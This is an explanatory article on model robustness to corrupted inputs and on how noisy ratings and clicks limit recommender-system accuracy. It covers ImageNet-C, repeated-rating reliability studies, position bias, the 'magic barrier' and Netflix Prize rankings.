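A large model can still be unstable, because the size given by the theorem is necessary but not sufficient. About nd parameters are enough for a smooth fit to exist, but training may not find it. L measures the steepest change anywhere, which may be far from any real input, and a model can have a large L while its average slope is tiny. Bubeck and Sellke suggest, in an estimate they call speculative, that robust ImageNet models might need 10 to 100 billion parameters. The robustly trained networks of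 the time had 0.1 to 1 billion. The estimate depends on a guess about how many dimensions the images really vary in.

Later work has relaxed the conditions. In *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022) allow any distribution of inputs within a bounded space, but their bound for neural networks, √(n/p), is weaker because it lacks the factor d. They also prove a bound of order n^(1/d) for models of any size. With two inputs and 10,000 noisy examples, this second bound is about 100, because the examples are so crowded that contradictory labels lie close together. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) includes a version for examples that depend on one another, such as successive plays by one listener.

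### Have larger models closed the gap?

In 2019, image classifiers were much less accurate on damaged images than on clean ones. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of damage, such as noise, blur, snow and heavy compression, to ImageNet test images at five levels of severity. For each kind, a network's score is its total error over the five levels divided by the total for AlexNet, an older network. The mean corruption error is the average of these scores, expressed as a percentage, so AlexNet's is 100. ResNet-50, a much more accurate network, scored 76.7. Most of that gain came from its higher accuracy on clean images, and damage still added about as many errors as it had for AlexNet.

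A companion test, ImageNet-P, measures stability by counting how often the predicted label changes during short sequences in which an image changes slightly from frame to frame.

Results on ImageNet-C have since improved greatly. *DINOv3* (2025) reports an error of 19.6 for a model with 7 billion parameters, compared with 24.1 for its predecessor, DINOv2. EVA-CLIP is larger, with 18 billion parameters, but had an error of 33.0, so size isn't the only factor.

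Part of the improvement may come from training on the same kinds of distortion used in the tests. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, note that web image collections already contain blurred, noisy and compressed pictures. They therefore designed six distortions that are rare online, such as rebuilding a picture from small tiles of other pictures. One large network trained on web images correctly identified 99.8% of undistorted images, but only 45.2% of these mosaics and 24.6% of images covered with stickers. After training on the distortions, it identified 80.6% of the mosaics and 67.4% of the stickered images, so the images still held enough information to identify most objects.

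People found the distorted images hard too, and the best models matched or beat the best of 19 human observers on most of the distortions. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) reports that people did better than models when geometric patterns were laid over pictures. Six people stayed above 93% accuracy at every pattern strength, while the best of five models fell to about 87% at the highest. They had unlimited time, whereas the *LAION-C* observers saw each image for 2.5 seconds, so we can't tell from these studies whether machine vision is now as robust as human vision.

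Zimmerli and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of more data from that of larger models. They took 36 models, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, and tested them on colour changes, overlaid patterns, new backgrounds, artistic versions of objects and the ImageNet-C corruptions. They defined the failure rate as the share of initially correct answers that became wrong. Ten times more training data was associated with a failure rate 3.2 percentage points lower, but larger datasets usually come with larger models. After adjusting for model size, the reduction from ten times more data was only 0.46 points, compared with 12.5 points for a model ten times larger. The split is approximate because the study compared existing models, which also differ in design and training.

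A closer comparison uses three models with the same architecture.

| Training images | Average failure rate | Failure rate under the heaviest circle pattern |
|---|---|---|
| MetaCLIP, 400 million | 27.1% | 83.0% |
| MetaCLIP, 2.5 billion | 24.3% | 77.3% |
| DFN, 2 billion, filtered for quality | 24.0% | 87.7% |

About six times more data from the same source lowered the average by 2.8 points. The filtered collection did equally well on average but worst under the heavy pattern. Zimmerli and colleagues suggest that the filter may have removed pictures of partly hidden objects, leaving the model few to train on.

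Models that answer questions about images also lose accuracy when the images are poor, and larger models are not always steadier. In *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), strong zoom blur lowered InternVL3.5's accuracy by 11.1 points in the 4-billion-parameter version, 12.3 in the 8-billion version and 9.6 in the 14-billion version. In *Modality Fault Lines* (2026), the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Flash fell from 78.7% with light image noise to 67.8% with heavy noise, while Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus fell only from 73.6% to 70.4%.

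### Adding noise on purpose

A developer can also make a model steadier without collecting more data, by adding random noise to the training inputs. The sequel example shows why this works. Suppose the ratings of the first film are exact, and the developer adds noise v with mean zero and variance s² to each one. For a slope b, the squared error averaged over the noise is

(y − bx)² + b²s².

The first term is the ordinary error, and the second penalises steep slopes. With s² = 0.25, the best slope is 0.8β, the same as when the ratings themselves had an error variance of 0.25. The forecast now responds less to an error in a rating, but it is less accurate when the ratings are exact.

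*Training with Noise Is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (Bishop, 1995) extended this result to neural networks. For small amounts of noise, the extra term penalises the network's first derivatives, which measure how fast its output changes with each input. Penalties of this type are called Tikhonov regularisation, and the penalty λ(|p|² + |q|²) in matrix factorisation is closely related. *Regularization and Complexity Control in Feed-forward Networks* (Bishop, 1995) compared added noise with early stopping and with using a penalty directly. Bishop found the three methods closely similar and recommended the penalty for most practical purposes.

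*Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) reports that training a model to undo damage to its internal representation of an image reduced the accuracy lost to severe noise from 4.5 to 3.1 points on one set of questions. But such methods mainly protect against the kind of disturbance used in training, as the *PRBench* results for noisy images showed.

Added noise can't correct a systematic error either. Random changes to the aunt's play counts would make her recommendations less sensitive to any single play, but the counts would still be centred on totals that include her nephew's songs.

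## How faithfully do ratings and clicks record what people like?

Researchers can check a viewer's rating of *Shrek* by asking them to rate the film again, since there is no record of their true opinion to compare it with. If the two ratings differ, either one of them contains an error or the viewer has changed their mind. Clicks and plays are harder to check because researchers can't repeat someone's first encounter with a headline. Studies of behaviour therefore rely on clues, such as how long a visit lasted.

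### Rating the same film twice

*Recommending And Evaluating Choices In A Virtual Community Of Use* (Hill, Stead and colleagues, 1995) describes an early film recommender that worked by email. It sent each user a list of 500 films, and the user rated the ones they had seen from 1 to 10. Six weeks later, the researchers asked 100 users to rate the same list again, and 22 did. Three sent back exactly their original ratings, which the researchers took to be copies and left out. For the other 19, the correlation between the first and second ratings was 0.83.

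If nobody's opinion changed in six weeks and the errors on the two occasions were unrelated, this correlation equals the reliability of the ratings. About 83% of the variation would then reflect real differences in opinion, and 17% would be error. If the ratings had a standard deviation of 2 points, the typical error in a single rating would be 2 × √0.17 = 0.82 points.

The reliability figure depends on which films are on the list. In this example the total variance is 4, of which 0.68 is error and 3.32 is real. If people's opinions of the listed films differed less, the real variance might be only 1, and the same amount of error would reduce the reliability to 1 / 1.68 = 0.60. A correlation is also unaffected by a shift that applies equally to all of a person's ratings. Someone who rated every film one point higher the second time would still have a correlation of 1. The 19 people who rated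 a long list twice as a favour to researchers were also probably more careful than most.

In *Is seeing believing?* (Cosley and colleagues, 2003), 212 participants repeated their earlier rating 60% of the time, and the correlation between their earlier and later ratings was 0.70. Hill found a higher correlation, 0.83, in a smaller group, but the people, films and rating scales also differed, so the gap doesn't show that one group was more careless.

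The same study found that when the system displayed a predicted rating, people's own ratings moved towards it. Suppose Dev would give a film 3 stars, but the page predicts 4 and he enters 4. The service then records a rating that matches its prediction, although the prediction was a star too high. Asking him to rate the film again may not reveal the error. If the page shows the same prediction, he may well enter 4 again, and the matching ratings will look reliable. Cosley and colleagues point out that ratings influenced in this way may also be less useful for making recommendations to other people.

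A later study, *Coherence and Inconsistencies in Rating Behavior* (Said and Bellogín, 2018), surveyed 306 users of Moviepilot, a commercial film site. They gave 6,299 new ratings to films they had already rated on the site. These ratings were not added to the users' profiles and did not affect their recommendations. Users could skip any film, and they may have skipped the ones they were least sure about, which would make them look more consistent than they were. Each new rating could be compared with only one earlier rating, so the study could not separate errors from changes of taste.

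### Why three ratings are better than two

A correlation of 0.90 between two rounds of ratings could mean that opinions stayed the same and 10% of the variation was error, or that there were no errors but opinions changed. A third round helps to distinguish these explanations. Random errors lower the correlation equally for every pair of rounds, but if opinions drift, the first and third rounds agree less than consecutive rounds do.

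Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver used this method in 2009 with 118 people, who rated 100 films in three trials. The correlations were 0.8986 between the first and second trials, 0.9028 between the second and third, and 0.8783 between the first and third. The last is the lowest, which is consistent with a slight drift in opinions.

To calculate the reliability R, let s₁₂ be the correlation between people's true opinions at the first and second trials, and s₂₃ the same for the second and third. Errors weaken each observed correlation by the factor R, so

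r₁₂ = R × s₁₂, r₂₃ = R × s₂₃, and r₁₃ = R × s₁₂ × s₂₃.

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third removes both unknown opinion correlations:

R = r₁₂ × r₂₃ / r₁₃ = 0.8986 × 0.9028 / 0.8783 = 0.924.

Error therefore made up 7.6% of the variation. Dividing each observed correlation by R gives the correlation between true opinions: 0.973 between the first and second trials, 0.977 between the second and third, and 0.951 between the first and third. About three quarters of the disagreement between the first two trials came from error, and the rest came from changes of opinion.

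The calculation assumes that ratings were equally reliable in all three trials, and that any change of opinion after the second trial was independent of any change before it. It also assumes that errors in different trials were unrelated, which is doubtful because people remember what they answered. Suppose the true reliability is 0.8, opinions never change, and memory gives the errors in any two trials a correlation of 0.5. Every observed correlation is then 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, and the formula gives a reliability of 0.9. Adding a fourth trial would not reveal the problem if people still remembered their earlier answers.

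The typical difference between two trials ranged from 0.557 to 0.816 stars, depending on the comparison. Both ratings contribute to that difference. If their errors are independent and equally large, and opinions don't change, the typical error in one rating is that difference divided by √2, or about 0.39 to 0.58 stars.

People repeated extreme ratings more consistently than middling ones, partly because of the scale. Someone who thinks a film is worth 5 stars can only err downwards, while someone who thinks it is worth 3 can err in either direction. People were also more consistent when films likely to get similar ratings appeared together, but those who rated quickly were no less consistent than those who took their time. These effects of rating value and order suggest that natural noise has at least some pattern, although *Critique on Natural Noise in Recommender Systems* (Al Jurdi, Bou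 Abdo and colleagues, 2021) describes it as having none and therefore being hard to model.

### Five ratings of one trailer

For *The Magic Barrier Revisited*, Jasberg and Sizov (2017) recruited 67 people from Germany, Austria and Switzerland, who watched ten film and television trailers and rated them in five trials. Only five of the trailers counted toward the results. The other five were distractors, meant to make it harder for people to remember their earlier ratings.

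According to the paper, only 35% of users always gave the same answer, about 50% used two different ratings, and 15% used three or more. These figures probably describe person-trailer pairs rather than people. With 67 people and five trailers, there were 335 pairs, and the ratings varied in 213 of them, leaving 36% constant. The share of people who rated all five trailers consistently must have been lower, unless the same people were consistent every time. Depending on the trailer, between 50% and 90% of participants changed their rating at least once.

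The 36% figure can't be compared directly with the 60% agreement that Cosley and colleagues found, because five answers have more chances to differ than two. In a simple model, a person gives their usual rating with probability p each time and one particular neighbouring rating otherwise. The probability of five identical answers is p⁵ + (1 − p)⁵, which is 0.36 when p is about 0.815. Any two answers would then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², or about 70% of the time. By this rough measure, the people rating trailers were slightly more consistent than those rating films.

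Most pairs varied little, but a few varied a lot, so a small number of answers contribute much of the error. This matters to a service that gives everyone's ratings the same weight. The limit this inconsistency places on any recommender's accuracy has to be calculated separately.

The distractors may have weakened people's memories, but Jasberg and Sizov couldn't check whether the memories were gone. The experiment also measured opinions of trailers, which may be less settled than opinions of films that people have watched in full. Repeating the ratings also doesn't reveal a consistent error. If Dev gives every foreign film an extra star because he thinks he ought to like them, he may do so in all five trials, and his ratings will then appear reliable.

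### Clicks by mistake

People can give implicit feedback by accident. *Unbiased Filtering Of Accidental Clicks in Verizon Media Native Advertising* (2023) describes people who tap an advertisement, land on the advertiser's page and go straight back. Some mistake the advertisement for an ordinary article. Others touch it while trying to press something next to it, and a few site owners design pages this way on purpose.

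The log doesn't mark these clicks as accidents. The main clue is dwell time, here the time a person spends away before returning. The Verizon Media paper labels a click as accidental if the dwell time is below a threshold, for example three seconds. This works only in hindsight, because the system chooses which advertisement to show before there is any dwell time to measure.

A fixed time threshold will mislabel some clicks. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 clicks are accidents and 180 of those last under three seconds, while 40 of the 800 deliberate clicks are equally short because the person saw at once that the page was no use to them. A three-second threshold would label 220 clicks as accidents, including 40 deliberate ones, and miss 20 real accidents. A longer threshold would catch more accidents but also discard more deliberate clicks.

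*You Must Have Clicked on this Ad by Mistake!* (2018) estimates the groups from the data instead of choosing a threshold in advance. It treats dwell times on mobile advertisements as a mixture of three overlapping distributions, for accidental, short and long visits. Such a model can give a two-second visit a probability of being an accident. But it groups visits only by duration, and calling the shortest group "accidental" is an interpretation, because nobody asked the people whether they had meant to click.

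### Clicks that depend on position

People click more on items at the top of a list, whether or not those items suit them better. This tendency is called position bias. *A Study of Position Bias in Digital Library Recommender Systems* (2018) measured it with ten million recommendations of related articles in the digital library Sowiport and the reference management program JabRef. The system shuffled some lists at random, so the first article in those lists was no more relevant on average than the others. Any extra clicks it got must have come from its position.

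In Sowiport, articles in first place had a click rate of 0.189%, 53% higher than expected without position bias. In JabRef, the rate was 1.276% against an expected 0.683%, or 87% higher. If JabRef showed two equally relevant articles 10,000 times each, one always in first place and the other getting clicks at the expected rate, the first would get about 128 clicks and the second about 68. A model that treated clicks as a measure of liking would score the first article nearly twice as high. If the system then kept that article in first place, its position would raise its clicks again the next month, and the ranking would appear to be correct.

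Not all of the extra clicks are false positives, because someone who clicks an article for its position may still find it useful. Position bias also affects the articles that nobody clicks, because few people may look as far down as tenth place. The study measured only clicks, so it can't show how many people liked what they opened.

### Two people, one account

An interviewee in *How does the User's Knowledge of the Recommender Influence their Behavior?* (2021) shared a Netflix account with a relative and found the recommendations irrelevant because they mixed both people's preferences. According to *Guess Who Rated This Movie* (2014), households often share an account even when a service offers additional accounts, which may give access to only some of its features. Services have also avoided requiring separate accounts because users find log-in screens a nuisance.

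Ratings from a shared account can all be accurate and still mislead a model. Suppose Dev, who likes animation, shares his account with a sister who prefers live action. He gives *Shrek* and *The Triplets of Belleville* 4 stars, and she gives *The Dark Knight Rises* and *Memento* 4 stars. With the film numbers used earlier, in which −1 means animation and +1 live action, the two preferences cancel. The best-fitting pair for the account is (0, 0), so the model predicts 3 stars for every film, as it would for one person with no preferences.

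*Guess Who Rated This Movie* presents a method for finding shared accounts from their ratings alone. In matrix factorisation, one person's ratings should roughly fit a single list of preference numbers. If two lists fit an account much better than one, two people may be using it. The method could find about 70% of the shared accounts, but 40% of the accounts it selected had only one user. Someone who likes children's films on Saturday mornings and horror films at night may look like two people.

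### Curiosity

A person can also click on purpose and then dislike what they find, because they have to decide before reading the article or hearing the song. The click therefore measures the appeal of the headline, cover or title. Sguerra, Hennequin and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty in Repeated Implicit Feedback as a Measure of Reliability*, give curiosity as one reason implicit feedback is noisy. They also mention that people may leave a session open while doing something else, so a long dwell time doesn't prove interest either.

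### Counting false positives

Researchers who test ways of removing noise need to know which interactions in their data are false. No large dataset has this information, so they apply a rule to decide. *Are We Really Making Recommendations Robust?* (Zeng, Lu and Zhang, 2025) lists the results for three standard datasets: MovieLens-100K (film ratings), Adressa (clicks on a news site) and Yelp (reviews of restaurants and similar businesses).

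| Dataset | Users | Interactions | Rule for a false positive | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K | 944 | 79,619 | Rating below 3 | 15.89% |
| Adressa | 212,231 | 419,491 | Reading time under 10 seconds | 60.67% |
| Yelp | 45,548 | 1,672,520 | Rating below 3 | 15.58% |

The false-positive shares in this table depend partly on the cutoff for liking an item, so they don't show that news clicks are four times as noisy as film ratings. For MovieLens and Yelp, researchers treat every rating as if it were a click, then count those below 3 stars as false positives. If they also counted 3s, the shares would rise without any change in people's behaviour.

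The labels also contain the errors found when people rate the same item more than once. A person who gives a film 2 stars today might have given it 3 last week, which would have made the label a true positive instead of a false one. A 2-star rating also isn't noise if the system is meant to predict what people will watch, because the person did choose the film.

The Adressa rule has different problems. Ten seconds may be enough to read a football score and leave satisfied, while a page left open during lunch counts as a good read. The dataset also has only about two clicks per user. Removing the clicks classed as false under the rule leaves 165,004 for 212,231 people, an average of 0.78 each. Even if the rule were always right, many readers would have no clicks left.

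### Does playing a song more mean liking it more?

Hu and colleagues proposed a formula for television in which confidence grows with every viewing. Sguerra and colleagues note that researchers and companies commonly assume more plays make a preference more certain, but have seldom tested this assumption. Sguerra and colleagues tested it with data from Deezer, the music streaming service where they work.

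The dataset has about 11 million interactions between 40,600 users and 12,500 tracks, from July 2022 to May 2023. The researchers excluded tracks played in the preceding six months to follow each person from their first encounter with a song. An interaction counts as a listen if the person plays the track for at least 30 seconds, and as a skip otherwise. They then asked how the chance of a listen depends on how many times the person has listened to that track before.

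For each number of earlier listens, they estimated this chance with a Beta distribution, which describes how plausible each value between 0 and 1 is. They started from Beta(5, 5), which is centred on 0.5 and is equivalent to five imaginary listens and five skips. To update it, they added the real listens to the first number and the real skips to the second.

Suppose 100 people have each played a track ten times, and the next time it comes on, 80 listen and 20 skip. The distribution becomes Beta(85, 25), with a mean of 85 / 110 = 0.77, and 95% of its probability lies between about 0.69 and 0.85. Now suppose only ten people have reached 50 plays, and the next time the track comes on, eight listen and two skip. The observed share is again 80%, but Beta(13, 7) has a mean of 0.65 and a 95% range of about 0.45 to 0.85.

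The mean and the range capture different kinds of uncertainty. A mean near 0.5 indicates that people at that stage are about as likely to skip as to listen, so an individual listen or skip is hard to predict. A wide range indicates too few observations to estimate that chance well. More data narrows the range but doesn't make people's behaviour more predictable.

In the Deezer data, the chance that a user would listen to a song rose until about ten plays and then declined. Psychologists have found the same pattern in other settings. People at first like something more as it becomes familiar (the mere exposure effect), and then they tire of it. A listener who has played a song twice may therefore not care for it, or may not have had time to grow fond of it.

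The average at 40 plays of a song describes only the small group of people who liked it enough to play it that many times, so the curve doesn't show how one person's interest changes.

The chance of a listen also depended on the time between plays. It was high when people replayed a song immediately, and it peaked again after about 24 hours. Deezer's *Uncertainty in Repeated Implicit Feedback as a Measure of Reliability*, a shorter account of the study for general readers, suggests that people are often doing the same thing a day later, such as commuting or exercising. It gives a ninth play after a one-day gap as an example of a reliable signal, and a fortieth play after very long gaps as an example of a much less consistent one.

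### Using the uncertainty as a weight

Sguerra and colleagues next combined the number of plays with the time since the last one, and used the results to weight the records that train a matrix factorisation model. One version divides the mean by the sum of the range's width and a constant c, then adds up these values across all of a person's interactions with a track. With c set at 0.1 for illustration, an interaction from the first group in the example above would count for 0.77 / (0.1 + 0.16), or about 3.0, and one from the second group would count for 0.65 / (0.1 + 0.40), or 1.3.

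They compared several weightings on the Deezer data and on listening records from the music site Last.fm. For each user, the model had to find two hidden tracks that the user had not played during the training period. The table compares the best older weighting for each dataset with the best new one.

| Dataset | Score | Best older weighting | Best new weighting | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
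| Deezer | Recall@10 | 2.385% | 2.467% | 3.4% |
| Deezer | NDCG@10 | 1.289% | 1.349% | 4.7% |
| Last.fm | Recall@10 | 3.434% | 3.51% | 2.2% |
| Last.fm | NDCG@10 | 1.990% | 2.049% | 3.0% |

The gains are small in absolute terms. The test hid two tracks for each of about 20,800 Deezer users, or about 41,600 tracks in total. The older weighting placed about 992 of them in the top ten, and the new one about 1,026. The differences are statistically significant (p < 0.001), but the repeated runs differed only in the model's random starting point. The tests therefore show that the gain doesn't depend on a lucky start, but not how much it would vary with a different group of listeners.

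The best formula also differed between the datasets. The version that divides by the range did best on Deezer by these two scores, but on Last.fm it did worse than an older logarithmic weighting. The best version on Last.fm added up the means and took a logarithm. Sguerra and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the Last.fm data. These data don't record how long people listened, so the researchers had to infer skips from the time between one track and the next.

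Under the new weights, more plays still mean more certainty to some extent, because every play adds a positive amount to a track's total, though some add less than others. Half of the pairs of listener and track in the training data had only one play. A first play has no earlier play from which to measure a time gap, so the model uses its starting assumption of 0.5. The improvement therefore has to come from tracks that people played more than once.

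The hidden tracks are also listening records, so a higher score can't show that people liked the tracks more. The weights depend only on the number of plays and the time between them, and are based on the average behaviour of all listeners. Sguerra and colleagues suggest adding context in future work, for example to recognise Christmas songs or background music for studying. Without it, the model treats a lullaby that a parent plays for a child every evening as an especially reliable sign of the parent's taste, because the plays fall on the 24-hour peak. This continues at least until the play count is high enough for the peak to fade.

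## Is there a ceiling on how accurate a recommender can be?

The magic barrier is the lowest prediction error any recommender can be expected to achieve, given how inconsistently users rate. Suppose a recommender could predict exactly the rating Dev would give each film on average, across his good and bad days. It would predict 4 stars for *Shrek*, and if he happened to press 3 one evening, the prediction would be off by a star. A better model couldn't remove this error, because it comes from the rating used to check the prediction. *The Magic Barrier of Recommender Systems* (Bellogín, Said and de Vries) traces the name to Herlocker and colleagues (2004), who wondered whether recommenders were already reaching such a limit.

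### Why a perfect predictor still makes errors

Said, Jain and colleagues (2012), in *Users and Noise*, worked out the mathematics, which Said and Bellogín later set out in full. Write a rating as r = μ + ε. Here μ is the average of the ratings a user would give the film if asked many times, and ε is the error on this occasion, which averages zero. If the model predicts f, the squared error is

(f − r)² = (f − μ)² − 2(f − μ)ε + ε².

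The middle term averages zero because ε does, which leaves

expected squared error = (f − μ)² + Var(ε).

The first part is the model's own error, and the second is the variance of the user's error. A perfect predictor has f = μ for every user and film, so only the second part remains. Its RMSE is

B = √(average of Var(ε)).

If single ratings are typically off by half a star, B is 0.5 stars. Because the squared errors add, a model whose own error is also half a star has an RMSE of √(0.25 + 0.25) ≈ 0.71 stars, not 1.

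The middle term disappears only if the predictions are unrelated to the errors. Showing users a prediction can break this condition by pulling their ratings towards it. Mood can break it too. If Dev rates ten films on a generous evening, a model trained on nine of those ratings can predict that the tenth will also be high. In both cases, the score can fall below B even though the model is no better at predicting the user's usual opinion. Said and Bellogín regard a score at or below the barrier as a likely sign of overfitting to noise. This suspicion is reasonable if the developers have tuned the model repeatedly on the same test ratings.

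### Getting the barrier from two ratings

To estimate B, researchers need people to rate the same film more than once. *Users and Noise* used the pairs of ratings from the Moviepilot survey, which covered 2,329 films on a scale from 0 to 10 in half-point steps. *Estimating the Magic Barrier of Recommender Systems* presents first results from a study of repeated ratings. It defines the barrier as the expected squared error instead of its root, so a typical error of half a point gives a barrier of 0.25.

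Calculating a barrier from pairs of ratings is easy to get wrong. If the two ratings' errors are independent, each with standard deviation σ, their difference has variance 2σ², so the typical difference is √2 times the typical error. Two published formulas get this factor wrong, in opposite directions.

| Calculation from two ratings | Estimate when they typically differ by 1 point |
|---|---|
| Spread around their mean, dividing the squares by 2 (Said and Bellogín) | 0.5 |
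| Difference divided by √2 | 0.71 |
| The difference itself (Bellogín and colleagues) | 1 |

The first figure is too low because the mean of two ratings is usually closer to them than the person's true average is. The last figure is the RMSE of a recommender that predicts a person's second rating by repeating their first. Its predictions therefore include the error in the first rating, which a perfect predictor's would not.

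In the 2009 film study by Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver, the typical difference was 0.557 to 0.637 stars for films that people rated in both of the trials compared. Dividing by √2 gives a floor for recommenders of about 0.39 to 0.45 stars, so here too it would be a mistake to use the undivided figures as the floor.

The true floor could be higher than the corrected estimate if people partly remember their first answer. The errors in the two ratings would then have a correlation c, and the variance of the difference between the ratings would be only 2σ²(1 − c). With c = 0.5, the typical difference equals σ, and the uncorrected range of 0.557 to 0.637 would be right by coincidence. Real changes of opinion have the opposite effect because they add to the difference. If they account for a quarter of the squared difference, the floor for a fixed opinion is about 13% lower.

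Repeated ratings also miss some of the luck involved in watching a film. *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) includes the viewer's mood, the company and the evening itself in its error term, and a forecast can't anticipate any of these. If Dev was tired when he saw *Memento*, both of his later ratings may be low, and comparing them won't reveal the effect of his tiredness because they will agree. The barrier for films that people haven't yet seen is therefore probably higher than an estimate from repeated ratings.

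### A substitute for asking twice

Most datasets have only one rating per person and film, so they contain no direct evidence of inconsistency. As a substitute, Bellogín and colleagues measured how much a person's ratings vary within each genre. In their made-up example, one user gives action films 4, 4 and 3, comedies 1 and 2, and horror films 3 and 3. The standard deviations are 0.58, 0.71 and 0, for a total of 1.28. Another user rates the same action films 5, 4 and 3, the comedies 1 and 5, and the horror films 2 and 5, for a total of 5.95. The first user is more "coherent", and the researchers expected such people to have a lower barrier.

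Among the Moviepilot users, the best version of the coherence measure had a rank correlation of −0.455 with each person's estimated barrier. It grouped films by emotion keywords and gave more weight to keywords with many ratings. Treating all films as one group did almost as well, at −0.432, so most of the correlation came from how widely a person's ratings were spread. Coherence is therefore a rough guide to the barrier. Someone who loves half of all comedies and hates the rest looks incoherent, but may give exactly the same ratings next year.

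Bellogín and colleagues then split users into an easy and a difficult half by coherence and tested a standard recommender on each. The table also shows the results of training a separate model for each half. The overall figures for separate training are calculated here, using the mix of test ratings implied by the joint results.

| Dataset and training | RMSE, easy half | RMSE, difficult half | RMSE, everyone |
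|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens (1 to 5), joint | 0.974 | 1.195 | 1.090 |
| MovieLens, separate | 0.933 | 1.226 | 1.089 |
| Moviepilot (0 to 100), joint | 20.08 | 26.28 | 23.10 |
| Moviepilot, separate | 19.28 | 28.22 | 23.8 |

Separate training made predictions more accurate for the easy users but less accurate for the difficult ones. Overall accuracy barely improved on MovieLens and fell on Moviepilot. The higher errors for difficult users don't prove that they are inconsistent. A model that can explain only part of the variation in people's ratings will make larger errors for users whose ratings vary more, even if those users never contradict themselves.

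### The Netflix Prize

The best-known attempt to lower an RMSE was the Netflix Prize, which ran from 2006 to 2009. Netflix offered $1 million to the first team to predict its customers' ratings with an RMSE 10% lower than its own system's. When progress slowed at around 8%, Max asked on the blog of the research group GroupLens whether the teams had reached a limit set by people's inability to express their own preferences accurately. In the same post, Max admitted having thought before the contest that recommenders were already at that limit. The winning team showed that they were not by improving on Netflix's system by more than 10%, with an RMSE of 0.8567.

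Jasberg and Sizov estimated the limit on accuracy in the Netflix Prize. Netflix had not asked customers to rate films twice, so they used the inconsistency they had measured in the 67 people in their trailer experiment. They gave each of the 2.8 million Netflix test ratings a random error variance drawn from a distribution fitted to that experiment. The resulting barrier was 0.6687, which is 0.1880 below the winning score and would leave room for an improvement of about 20%.

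This is weak evidence for the exact position of the barrier, because 67 people rating trailers may not resemble Netflix's customers rating films. The barrier also depends on how one analyses the experiment's data. Jasberg and Sizov report a barrier of 0.733 for the experiment, but they count only the 213 pairs of person and trailer whose ratings varied. Including the 122 pairs whose ratings were constant lowers it to 0.58. They also calculate the variance of five ratings by dividing by five, which underestimates it, instead of by four. With both changes, the barrier is 0.65.

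The next table splits the winner's squared error (0.8567² = 0.734) into noise and everything else, to show how much the choice of floor matters.

| Assumed floor | Share of squared error due to noise | Typical remaining error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.39 (2009 film study, low) | 21% | 0.76 stars |
| 0.45 (2009 film study, high) | 28% | 0.73 stars |
| 0.6687 (trailer experiment) | 61% | 0.54 stars |

Jasberg and Sizov also checked whether the winning score was far enough above the barrier to rule out an overlap due to chance. Their rule requires a gap of at least six standard deviations of the barrier, three for each score. They give this threshold as 0.1587, which is six times the square root of 0.0007. That would be correct if 0.0007 were a variance, but they call it a standard deviation, and their formula for the spread supports that reading. The threshold should then be 6 × 0.0007 = 0.0042.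 Their conclusion still holds, since the gap is barely above the published threshold but about 45 times the corrected one. However, the 0.0007 covers only how much a perfect predictor's score would vary if the same customers rated the same films again. It doesn't include the much larger uncertainty about whether trailer ratings are a good guide to film ratings.

### Why good systems are hard to rank

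As a model approaches the barrier, further improvements have less effect on its score. If e is the model's own error, its RMSE is √(B² + e²). With a barrier of B = 0.5, reducing e from 0.6 to 0.5 lowers the RMSE by 0.074, from 0.781 to 0.707. Reducing e by the same amount, from 0.1 to zero, lowers the RMSE by only 0.010, from 0.510 to 0.500.

Random variation in the score doesn't shrink in the same way. For normally distributed errors, a perfect predictor's RMSE on N ratings has a standard deviation of about B / √(2N), which is 0.011 for 1,000 ratings. A gain of 0.010 is about that size, so a second round of ratings could easily put the worse model first. In simulations, Jasberg and Sizov took two copies of a perfect predictor and made both worse while keeping a fixed difference between them. The chance of ranking the two wrongly was highest when both were close to the barrier.

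In *Re-Evaluating the Netflix Prize* (2017), Jasberg and Sizov applied this reasoning to the competition's final leaderboard. They estimated a 24% chance that third and fourth place were in the wrong order, and a chance close to 50% for places 9 to 12. The paper describes 0.0006 as the variance of each score, but its percentages follow only if 0.0006 is the standard deviation.

These percentages are probably too high, because the calculation treats the scores as independent. Every team was scored on the same test ratings, so an unusually generous rating added almost the same error to similar predictions. For two systems with predictions f₁ and f₂, a rating error ε changes the difference between their squared errors by only 2(f₁ − f₂)ε. If the predictions typically differ by 0.1 stars and the rating errors are about 0.67 stars, the gap between the two scores over 2.8 million ratings varies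 randomly by about 0.00005, compared with 0.00085 if the scores were independent. A 24% chance of error implies a gap of about 0.0006 between third and fourth place, more than ten times the random variation of 0.00005, so the two would almost never swap. Places 10 and 11 had practically the same score, so no calculation could separate them.

Large shared test sets can thus rank systems that a small test could not. But users may not notice a difference of 0.0006 stars, and Herlocker and colleagues doubted in 2004 that users could perceive such small gains.

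### What people know that their ratings don't show

When a recommender's error is far above the barrier, the cause may be data that lack the information needed for a better prediction, rather than a poor algorithm. Chen and colleagues tested this with a prompt on the MovieLens homepage that asked members how they expected to rate films they had not seen. In 551 cases, involving 277 members, the member rated the film at least a day later.

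| Forecast | Correlation with the later rating |
|---|---|
| The member's own guess | 0.69 |
| Recommenders trained by the researchers | 0.54 to 0.59 |
| MovieLens's own prediction | 0.34 |

Adding members' own guesses to all the recommenders' predictions lowered the squared error by 26%, so better predictions were possible, but they required information from outside the ratings. For example, a member may love a director's earlier films without having rated them, or may have found the trailer dull. For old films with many ratings, the recommenders predicted at least as well as the members.

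A guess could also influence the later rating, since someone who has predicted 4 stars may be inclined to give 4. To check this, Chen and colleagues looked at films that members had rated years earlier and now reported as unseen. The new guesses correlated at 0.67 with the old ratings, which the guesses could not have affected. Selection bias is harder to dismiss, because members later rated the film for only a small fraction of their 26,020 guesses.

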